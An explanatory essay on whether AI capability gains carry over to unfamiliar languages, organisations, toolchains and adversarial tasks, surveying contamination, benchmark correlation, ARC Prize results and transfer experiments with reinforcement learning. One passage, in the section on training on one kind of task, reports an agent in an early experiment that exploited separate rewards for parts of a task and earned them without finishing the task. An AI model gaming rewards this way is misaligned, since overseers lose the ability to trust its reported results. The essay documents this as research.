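# Do AI capability gains carry over to new organisations, languages, tools and adversarial tasks?

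## Training data, new tasks and what counts as transfer

An AI model learns from examples. Its developers then test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and publish the scores. The people who use the model give it other work, such as their own contracts and code, in their own language and with their employer's software. Whether a higher benchmark score means better results on that work is a question about generalisation, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes roughly as carrying knowledge and strategies over from past experience to new experience.

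For decades researchers tested generalisation by shuffling one collection of data, training on one part and testing on the rest. This was undemanding because the test items, though new, came from the same source as the training items. Models became very good at such tests. On GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, scores rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. Hupkes and colleagues list many studies in which models with top scores on such tests did badly when the genre, the topic or just the formulation of the task changed.

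### What a model has already seen

The training distribution is the mix of data and tasks that developers trained a model on, including how often each kind appears. A task is out of distribution (OOD) if it is absent from that mix or very rare in it. Anyone with the archive can check whether a task is OOD for a spam filter trained on one company's mail, but almost nobody can check this for a current language model.

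Developers train models on text from much of the web, then on collections of tasks that they seldom publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosures and found that training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, though the index had also changed its indicators and list of companies.

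Publishing a model's training data does not always make it possible to tell whether a test is new to the model. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) could not determine whether OLMo2, a language model with open training data, had already seen their test sets. Searching such a large corpus was harder than they had expected, and their indirect checks were mostly inconclusive. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem in a toy setting, using a small model trained only on short stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no spelling mistakes, so the model has seen essentially no typos. Experimenters can then create inputs that are certainly unfamiliar, and control how unfamiliar they are, by choosing what share of the words get one typo each.

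Outside such toy examples, being out of distribution is a matter of degree. A build tool used only inside one company appears in no public corpus, but it may closely resemble a dozen public tools that do. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that when a pretrained model's score drops on a new test, the drop reflects the test's distance from everything the model saw in pretraining as well as in later training. The same test can therefore be a large shift for one model and a small one for another. Hupkes and colleagues provide a card for classifying experiments that lists "assumed" as one type of shift, and this is usually the honest choice for large commercial models.

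### Three kinds of shift

Shift is any difference between the training distribution and the tasks a model is given afterwards. When only the inputs change, statisticians call it covariate shift. For example, a bank clerk who learned on printed cheques may be given handwritten ones. Each cheque still has a definite correct amount, but it is harder to read.

The mix of tasks can also change while each task stays the same. Suppose a help desk resolves 90% of password problems and 50% of billing disputes. If four in five calls concern passwords and the rest concern billing, it resolves 82% of all calls. If those proportions are reversed, it resolves only 58%, even though it is as good at handling each type of call as before.

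In other cases the right answer to the same input changes. For example, a shop assistant who moves to a rival chain must now refuse refunds without a receipt, which the old employer allowed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. Old data may hold little information about the new setting in these cases, a difficulty that *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes for predictions from tables of records. Getting better at the old job would help the shop assistant much less than reading the new employer's refund policy.

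### Four ways a score can rise

A new model may score higher than its predecessor on a test of unfamiliar work for several reasons. The gain could be transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of tasks that were not in the training data. It could also come from coverage, meaning that the developers added that kind of task to the training data, or from contamination, meaning that the training data included the test tasks, their solutions or close copies. Or the model may have learned during the task, without any change to its parameters, by reading a manual, trying a command and adjusting after the error message. Giving both models the same documents and the same number of attempts ensures that neither gets more help, although the newer model may still make better use of it.

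An experiment on images shows most clearly how easily coverage in the training data can be mistaken for transfer. CLIP, a model that learns from captioned web pictures, had a reputation for recognising objects in drawings and paintings as well as in photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested the suspicion that CLIP had simply seen a lot of drawings in training. The researchers labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from artistic renditions, and used it to extract 57 million photographs from a web collection. A CLIP model trained only on those photographs identified 17.8% of the objects in a cleaned set of rendition tests. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, keeping the total fixed, accuracy on the rendition tests rose to 40.8%, while accuracy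 on photographs hardly changed. A model trained on an ordinary random sample of the web collection scored 39.6% on the rendition tests.

So more than half of the apparent robustness came from coverage in the training data. Transfer still helped, since models that had started with more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. It is hard to say whether the proportions are similar for a large language model in 2026, because outsiders cannot remove one kind of task from a commercial model's training data and retrain the model.

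Training a model on test questions, the most direct form of contamination, can raise its benchmark scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding six complete benchmarks to a small training set raised a model's average score on them from 42.5% to 53.3%. A subtler form of contamination comes from training tasks that share no wording with a test task but have the same solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of Olmo 3, a successor to OLMo2, for items that would teach a model to solve a given test item. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces set of competitive programming tasks. The best of the standard filters they tried removed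 6.5% of these duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues then split MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, into halves and trained the model further on rewritten versions of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, with equal gains on the half the model had not practised. On a related test built from detective stories, the score stayed near 28%. This is only weak evidence that the gains don't transfer, because the model was close to guessing on that test to begin with, and in the Python experiment a related benchmark did improve, from 55% to 67%. Still, the result undermines a common safeguard, the held-out set of test tasks that developers keep out of training. Such a set cannot separate transfer from coverage if it comes from the same benchmark as tasks the model has practised. Spiesberger's team recommends also reporting a control benchmark from the same field, on which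 the model scores well above chance.

### The level gap and the transfer ratio

People often confuse two numbers that compare performance on familiar and new tasks. F is the score on familiar tasks and N is the score on new ones, with 1 for the older model and 2 for the newer.

level gap = F − N

transfer ratio = (N₂ − N₁) / (F₂ − F₁)

If a model's score on familiar tasks rises from 60 to 80 while its score on new tasks rises from 40 to 50, the level gap widens from 20 to 30 points. The transfer ratio is 10/20, or 0.5, so half of the gain carried over. A developer who reports that the model has improved on new tasks and a critic who reports that it is falling further behind on them would both be right. The gap grows by the familiar gain multiplied by one minus the ratio (here 20 × 0.5, or 10 points), so it widens whenever familiar scores rise and the ratio is below one.

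The level gap is the more common of the two in the literature. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as a standard metric and reports that it follows different patterns in different language tests, some linear, some bent and some V-shaped. A ratio from one stretch of progress therefore need not hold over the next. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the familiar score is near its ceiling. If that score rises from 97 to 98 while the new one rises from 50 to 55, the ratio is 5, mostly because the familiar score had little room left to rise. Despite its name, the ratio does not show why the new score rose, because coverage and contamination also push it up.

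### The ImageNet re-creation

The classic demonstration of both numbers comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that served for years as the main benchmark of image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They gathered Flickr photographs from a similar period, paid crowdworkers to pick out those that showed the named object, and drew ten images for each of a thousand categories.

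Every model was less accurate on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best ones fell from about 83% to 72%. But the ranking barely changed, and each additional point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. Later models did not gain less and less on the new images, which is evidence against the common fear that years of tuning against the same test images had produced gains that would not carry over.

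The drop depended heavily on which photographs went into the test. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions from the same pool, which differed in how often crowdworkers had selected the images, and average accuracy relative to the original test changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the version meant to match the original. Recht's team had matched images on ratings from about ten workers each. Such ratings are noisy, and when an image from a generally poorer pool gets a high rating, chance has probably inflated it, so the "matched" images were really harder to identify. After collecting new ratings from 40 workers per image and correcting for the bias, Engstrom's team estimated that 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5, so most of what looked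 like a failure to generalise came from how the test was put together.

That is one reason to distrust comparisons in percentage points between tests of different difficulty. Another is that points are not worth the same everywhere. Going from 95% to 97% removes two fifths of the errors, and going from 50% to 52% removes a twenty-fifth. Recht and colleagues got a better fit on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. They offer a simple model of why, as an illustration only. Give each image a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and let the chance of a correct answer depend on skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier of skill s has a probit accuracy of

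(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

Scores on two tests with the same spread then rise equally as skill increases, and scores on the harder test are lower by a constant. In percentage points, the same rises look uneven because more cases fall in the middle of the bell curve than at the ends. The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion, as the last row below shows.

| Change of model | Familiar score | New score | Level gap | Ratio in points | Ratio on probit scale |
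|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example above | 60 → 80 | 40 → 50 | 20 → 30 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, from AlexNet (an early neural network) to the top model on the old test | 56.5 → 82.9 | 44.0 → 72.2 | 12.5 → 10.7 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Invented case near a ceiling | 80 → 95 | 40 → 60 | 40 → 35 | 1.33 | 0.63 |

Neither scale is the true one. A transfer ratio is hard to interpret without the four scores behind it.

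### Accuracy on the line, and off it

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how far the ImageNet pattern extends by evaluating more than 3,000 trained models on satellite images from later years, wildlife photographs from cameras in new places and several other shifts. In many of these cases, the models fell close to a straight line when their accuracy on new data was plotted against their accuracy on familiar data on probit axes. Accuracy on familiar data therefore predicted accuracy on new data well, even though the two differed. More training data or longer training moved a model along the line but not above it.

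One exception is a dataset in which the task is to recognise tumour tissue on slides from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on slides from a new hospital with different staining and imaging practices. The mathematical model in the same paper also assumes that the shift in data does not depend on the models being tested. The linear relationship can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, so tasks chosen to make a system fail need separate treatment.

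Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Oh and colleagues found this pattern in the hospital data and, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets. It happens when a clue such as the background of a photograph predicts the answer in the training data but misleads elsewhere. The more a model relies on that clue, the better it does on familiar data and the worse on new data. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because they compared too narrow a range of models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that adding enough wrong labels to the training data produces a similar reversal. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that 100 training runs of one language model design scored similarly on familiar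 sentences, but their accuracy on one category of new sentences ranged from 4% to 76%.

Success on one new test is also a poor guide to success on the next. Boglioni and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tried them on seven unfamiliar test sets. One model reached 86% on one set and 50%, no better than chance, on another. After controlling for accuracy on familiar data, they found that accuracy on one unfamiliar set could correlate positively or negatively with accuracy on another, depending on the model. The study covered a single task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so its figures may not apply to current systems, but its results are a reason to measure each kind of shift separately.

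### Four boundaries

Four boundaries often come up when language models are used for work: human language, programming language, organisation and toolchain. When the human language changes, for example from English to Swahili, the inputs look different but most of the right answers keep their meaning. Changing the programming language alters more, because the algorithm may carry over but correct Python code will not run in OCaml. A new organisation brings private documents, local conventions and unwritten rules, so the same request can call for a different answer, as with the refund. The toolchain is the set of tools, interfaces, libraries and build systems used for a task. For an agent, which is a model that acts in steps through such tools, the toolchain includes the harness, the software that gives the model tools, stores its notes and runs its actions.

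In practice these boundaries overlap. A model that moves from public code to a bank's internal systems may have to work with an unfamiliar programming language, house rules and build system all at once, and a single score will not show which of them lowered it.

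## Three views of how far capability gains carry

People who disagree about whether a better model will do better at unfamiliar work often accept the same test scores but differ over why the scores rise. Some think models are becoming more capable in general, so what improves them at one task tends to improve them at others. Others think models improve mainly at the kinds of work that developers add to the training data. A third group thinks the skill that carries over is working out an unfamiliar setting, which helps only where a model can try something and learn from the result. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and some are cited in support of more than one.

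### Gains are broad

When Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks. Developers now routinely publish such tables, and readers naturally take them to mean that better models are better at nearly everything. On this view, training on enough varied tasks teaches models ways of working that apply almost anywhere, such as splitting a problem into parts or checking an answer before giving it.

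OpenAI has come close to claiming full generality. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), the company calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, its first model of the "AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI as versatile as a person. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and called the model AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed his claim the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

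A more careful argument that capability gains carry over rests on benchmark scores. Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, which suggests that the benchmarks measure related skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as pairs from the same field (0.79).

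Such agreement makes it possible to sum up a model's scores in one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores climb from near 0 to near 100% as capability increases. The researchers used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduced 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Capability and difficulty affect scores only through the difference between them, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

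In this fit, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula gives them scores of 23% and 88%. On a harder one, with difficulty 3 and the same slope, it gives 1% and 26%. If the easier benchmark represents familiar work and the harder one new work, the transfer ratio in percentage points is only about 0.4, although by construction the same gain in capability raised both scores. A low ratio in points can therefore occur even when progress is fully general.

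The single number predicted actual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded results, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues say that capability is "of course" not really one number, and that they made the assumption for simplicity. Epoch AI applies the method to newer data in its Capabilities Index, which is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI warns that the index overestimates models optimised for particular benchmarks.

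Principal component analysis extracts a common factor without assuming that there is only one. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and looks for the weighted sum of columns that varies most from model to model. That sum is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the simplest case, with n benchmarks on a common scale and the same correlation r between every pair, the first component accounts for a share

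(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of the total variance. With 20 benchmarks, a share of one half corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

In Epoch AI's 2025 post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham, a researcher at the group, found that the first component accounted for roughly half of the variation in benchmark scores. All the large weights in this component were positive, from 0.19 for the hardest mathematics to 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, so it behaves like general capability. In batteries of tests given to people, the first component commonly accounts for a similar share, 40 to 60%. However, many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Burnham filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar cases, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

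The second component was much smaller and barely distinguishable from chance. Models with high values on it tended to score well at operating computers and poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague immediately recognised this as the pattern of Claude models, which had the five highest values. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on coding agents. Burnham took this as slight evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately.

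The main objection to the whole argument is that scores in different fields can correlate even when gains in one don't help the others. Suppose developers raise mathematics and translation scores by ten points a year through separate work. Over five years of models, the two scores will correlate perfectly. Laboratories do train on all the popular fields at once, and Epoch AI itself cautions that models released years apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Burnham calls a world with one underlying ability "deep" and one where abilities are developed separately "contingent", and concedes that benchmark scores look much the same in both.

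Defenders of broad gains can reply that training on everything at once does not rule out transfer between tasks. They can point to early language models that were trained only to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text, yet overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. But the web contains examples of many tasks, so these gains too may have come from tasks that appeared in the training data rather than from transfer. Burnham proposes a cleaner test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained on and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. Such a benchmark is hard to identify because of secrecy about training data.

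He also points out that AI developers may not need transfer. With enough money, they could keep raising every score by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", a phrase he takes from the writer Steve Newman. This works for benchmarks and popular kinds of work, but it helps less with a company's private build system, because AI developers can't collect data on it.

Later results have not settled the matter. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares separate indices for each field, which fix every benchmark's difficulty at its value in the general fit and re-estimate only the models' capabilities. Claude models were consistently better at software than their general index implied. They were worse at mathematics than it implied, but within a point for two recent versions. General ability may have raised their mathematics scores,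 or Anthropic may have trained them more on mathematics. The choice of benchmarks also still matters a good deal. Pixel Magazine reports that in September 2026 Epoch AI's index put GPT-6 Astra clearly in first place, while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it level with its predecessor and below a Claude model.

### Gains follow the training data

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, someone who learns a card game in three rounds shows more intelligence than a program that needs a million rounds to play equally well. A fair comparison has to account for what each already knew and how much each practised, because a developer with enough data can train a system to a high level of skill at almost any fixed task. Under this definition, a benchmark score alone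 provides little evidence of intelligence, and none of how a system will handle a task nobody prepared it for.

Chollet designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, to be as hard as possible to prepare for. Each puzzle shows two or more pairs of coloured grids, usually three, in which the second grid follows from the first by a rule that no other puzzle uses. The test-taker has two attempts to infer the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only ideas that children acquire very early, such as objects and small numbers. Between two and ten people without special training tried each puzzle in the second edition, ARC-AGI-2, and at least two of them solved it.

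ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet started to run competitions on these puzzles, reviewed the state of AI at the end of 2025. By then, models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer had made rapid progress. The best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* that these models' reasoning was still tied to their knowledge. They thought developers could reliably automate a kind of task if the pretraining data covered the relevant knowledge and there was some way to check the result. They argued that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way.

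Their evidence for the general claim is mostly a list of reasoning models' successes in various fields, including a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in a university programming contest. These fields have plenty of public material and answers that a program or an expert can check, so the successes fit the theory but don't show what happens where one of the conditions is missing. A better test would compare fields that are equally easy to check but differ in how much of their material is in the training data.

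The report's more specific evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning. ARC Prize's software gave the model each grid as an array of digits and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that the benchmark assigns to those digits. It must have been trained on a good deal of ARC material. The official test puzzles are private, but they resemble the public ones, and Chollet and colleagues think a model can now do well on the private puzzles because it is familiar with the public ones. They call this overfitting on knowledge. Spiesberger's team found the same weakness in another benchmark.

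Chollet and colleagues could not determine how much this had raised scores, or whether any developer had intended it. They also accept that reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those in their training data, provided the training covered the broader field. The report therefore supports the view that gains fade gradually as tasks get further from the training data better than the view that they stop abruptly.

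Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, reached a similar diagnosis. He said in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Patel, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was puzzled that models passed very hard tests but had much less economic effect than their scores suggested. He gave the example of a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

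Sutskever's explanation concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic check rewards successful attempts. Developers have to decide which tasks to build for this stage, whereas for pretraining they could use nearly all the text they had. Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration, often unintentionally, from the benchmarks on which they want the next model to look good. This would do little harm if models generalised well, but if they generalise poorly, benchmark scores will improve more than performance on everything else.

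Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He said most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and that models are like the first student, only more so. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, asked whether pretraining was any different, since it might already contain the 10,000 hours of practice. Sutskever answered that pretraining data was natural and plentiful, and that it was very hard to tell how a model relied on it.

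The comparison with people is difficult because people don't start from nothing. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but evolution may have supplied much of the necessary vision and movement. Sutskever accepts this and bases his argument on mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people learn these robustly from relatively few examples, they probably have a better way of learning than AI models do. He offered no measurements and said he could not discuss his own ideas for a remedy. His remarks are informed testimony about how laboratories choose their training tasks, but weaker evidence about how far any given gain carries.

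The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that Sutskever clarified his comments on progress three days after the interview, writing that scaling up current methods would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. So he did not retract his claim about generalisation.

Chollet has moved further, at least in his forecasts. In January 2026 the ARC Prize report still described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation as science fiction. After GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his expected date for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine. His definition gives him no reason to resist this change of mind about speed, since he had asked for a system that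 learns new games quickly.

### What carries over is the ability to learn on the job

A new employee who has never seen the company's software can often become useful within weeks by trying things, reading error messages and asking questions. Models may improve mainly in this ability to learn on the job. If so, a better model may do no better than its predecessor on its first attempt at an unfamiliar task, but much better by its twentieth.

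The ARC Prize report's main conclusion is about knowledge, but the report also contains much of the evidence for this view. Chollet and colleagues identify the refinement loop as the central theme of AI progress in 2025. In this loop, a system proposes a solution, tests it, and uses the result to improve it, repeating until the solution passes or the budget runs out. ARC puzzles suit this method because each comes with worked examples. A candidate rule that fails to reproduce them is wrong, and how it fails can suggest a better one.

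The loop takes several forms. Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang each had a language model write many candidate rules for each puzzle, kept the promising ones and had the model revise them. Berman's system wrote its rules in English, while Pang's wrote them in Python and drew on a growing library of useful pieces. Other teams used test-time training, which adjusts the model's parameters on the examples in each new puzzle. This technique produced the winning scores in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. A chain of written reasoning can also work as a loop when a model notices an error and goes back. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for its reasoning, and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

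Poetiq, a company that built a loop around Gemini 3 Pro, provides the clearest measurement of what a loop adds. The unmodified model solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 81 cents per puzzle. In Poetiq's loop, it solved 54% at $31 per puzzle, about 38 times the price. The company reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5 in the same loop. Nobody had retrained either model, so Gemini's 23-point gain came entirely from what happened during the task.

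CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a more extreme case. It has 76,000 parameters, compared with billions in large language models, and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and searches for the most compact description of the examples, which takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. It has no knowledge coverage in the ordinary sense, so some successes on unfamiliar tasks don't require coverage. But the scores are low, and its designers knew what kind of puzzle it would be given.

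For larger models, Chollet and colleagues argue that a refinement loop works only if the underlying model already knows enough about the field. Each harness they had seen was built for one kind of task, but they expected general versions to follow wherever a program or environment could supply feedback.

Studies of agents in unfamiliar settings test the view more directly, because an agent has to find out what the task is before it can do it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, describes a harness that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. In a summary that Marcus reproduces, ARC Prize credits Astra with "the most precise symbolic model of novel environments we've seen". In one game, Astra recorded the current level, the position of a rotating part and the lengths of several mechanisms, and worked out what each control did.

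Astra's result depended heavily on memory and tools. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% in one from OpenAI. The title overstates the point, because the model still has to write the good notes that a harness preserves. Still, a single capability score for the model can't show how well Astra copes with unfamiliar games, because that also depends on the software around it.

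Other researchers have drawn more pessimistic conclusions. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) suggests that AI systems struggle to learn from experience, based on EBR-bench, another test with an unfamiliar game. That was two months before Astra, so the difference may be due to the models or to the games. Marcus was impressed by Astra's written models of its environments, having argued for years that AI would need something like them. But he called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expected Astra to do best where answers are easy to verify.

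Sutskever belongs here too, because he thinks this ability matters most and current models largely lack it. He told Patel that a person "is not an AGI", because people lack most knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He imagines a superintelligence like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who could be sent to learn any job by trial and error. In August, Gilad (2026) reported in the Israeli newspaper Globes (*השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*) that Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, was close to launching a product meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time.

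Feedback is the weak point in how models learn. In plain reinforcement learning, a model that takes a thousand steps to reach an answer learns nothing until someone or something grades the answer. Sutskever contrasts this with a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that the last move was bad. Such a running judgement is called a value function, and he thinks people have an extremely robust one. A learner driver, for example, can tell how badly a lesson is going without an examiner in the car. In many workplaces, a newcomer has little besides this judgement to go on. A shop assistant who grants a refund against a new employer's policy gets no error message and may not hear about it for weeks.

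It is also unclear where this skill comes from. Developers can train models on games, terminals and simulated offices, rewarding them for exploring well. A gain on an unfamiliar game would then count as transfer because the game is new, but also as coverage because the model was trained to explore. This distinction matters little in settings that respond to experiments much as the training environments did, but more where a wrong guess does damage or the setting appears to accept a wrong answer.

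### What each view predicts

All three views are consistent with rising scores on new tasks, so distinguishing them depends on what else changed. If scores rise without relevant new training data or any chance to learn during the task, that favours the view that gains are broad. If they jump only after developers add data for one kind of task, and only on that kind of task, that favours the second view. If two models do equally badly on a first attempt, but the newer one does better once both can run their work and read the errors, the newer model has mostly improved at learning during the task.

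Different views may also be right in different cases. For example, a compiler gives fast, exact feedback on a program in an obscure language, but a speaker of a rare human language may not be available to correct a translation. Nobody named above has published predictions for every boundary, so the entries in the table are inferences from their positions, stated more sharply than most of those named would put them.

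| Boundary | If gains are broad | If gains follow the training data | If models get better at learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human language | A model that improves in English improves in nearly every language, including those with little text online | Gains shrink with the amount of training text in a language, and grow when developers add more | Gains are small on a first attempt, and larger when the model has a grammar, a dictionary or a speaker's corrections |
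| Programming language | Newer models write better code in rare languages without new training data in them | Gains concentrate in popular languages, and rare ones lag until developers add code or practice tasks | Newer models pull ahead once they can read the manual, run the code and see the errors |
| Organisation | Newer models handle private documents and house rules better from the first day | Gains carry over where the work resembles public examples, and fade where local practice departs from them | Gains depend on access to records, on corrections and on a memory of both; unwritten rules without feedback stay hard |
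| Toolchain | Models keep roughly the same ranking when the harness, tools or library versions change | Each model does best with the tools it practised on, and new versions cause errors until the next round of training | Clear error messages and lasting notes raise scores a lot, and help newer models more than older ones |
| Adversarially chosen tasks | Newer models solve many tasks that defeated older ones, even if developers never trained on them, and new failures become harder to find | Developers repair the failures they know about by adding data, and a fresh search soon finds others in thinly covered areas | Failures cluster where feedback is missing, late or misleading; elsewhere, more attempts and better tools remove many of them |

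## Whether training on one kind of task improves others

When a new model does better at unfamiliar work, outsiders usually can't tell why, because its developers changed many things at once and disclosed few of them. An experimenter can isolate one cause by training a copy of a model on a single kind of task, then testing both the copy and the original on other kinds. The experimenter can't use those tests to make any training decision, including how to reward the model and when to stop. Otherwise they may be keeping whichever version happens to do well on the tests.

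Some test tasks may have leaked into the model's pretraining data. But a leak would help both versions of the model, so it could explain a difference between them only if the added training made the leaked material easier to use.

As in the MuSR experiment, better scores on held-out tasks from the same collection are weak evidence of transfer, because the model may have learned the quirks of the tool formats, templates and grading programs that all the tasks share. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses such tasks only to check that the training worked at all. In an early version of the experiment, which rewarded stretches of a task separately, the model had exploited this by getting better at earning those rewards instead of finishing the task.

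### Training on mathematics

The first such experiments to attract wide attention date from 2025, when models were improving quickly at mathematics. Researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the rules of two tasks after training. In a card game, the player combines four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised training lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Its accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning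 and fell to 1.3% after supervised training. The instructions stated the new rules each time, so the supervised model had apparently stopped following them.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model only on mathematics improves its other skills. They used copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had been pretrained but not trained further. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four mathematics benchmarks from 27.7% to 53.8%. It also raised the score on a set of programming problems from 29.7% to 40.6%, a gain about 0.4 times as large as the gain in mathematics, and the average on four tests of skills such as conversation and instruction following from 45.7% to 53.2%. Supervised training on the same mathematics problems lowered the programming score to 21.9% and the average on the four other tests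 to 21.1%.

Reinforcement learning did less well in *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 18 public models before and after this training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points on the kinds of task in the training data and fell by 3.2 points on other kinds, where the change ranged from −28 to +24 points. Hu's team then trained a small model on 40,000 problems from one field at a time. Mathematics training helped with code but not with a group of tests that included law, medicine and finance. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between fields with similar patterns of reasoning.

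The starting model also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan's team. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. This may be because Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not. A model that has only been pretrained may learn from mathematics training to work through a problem before answering, which helps with almost any task but can be learned only once. Hu's small model had also had reasoning training before the experiment began.

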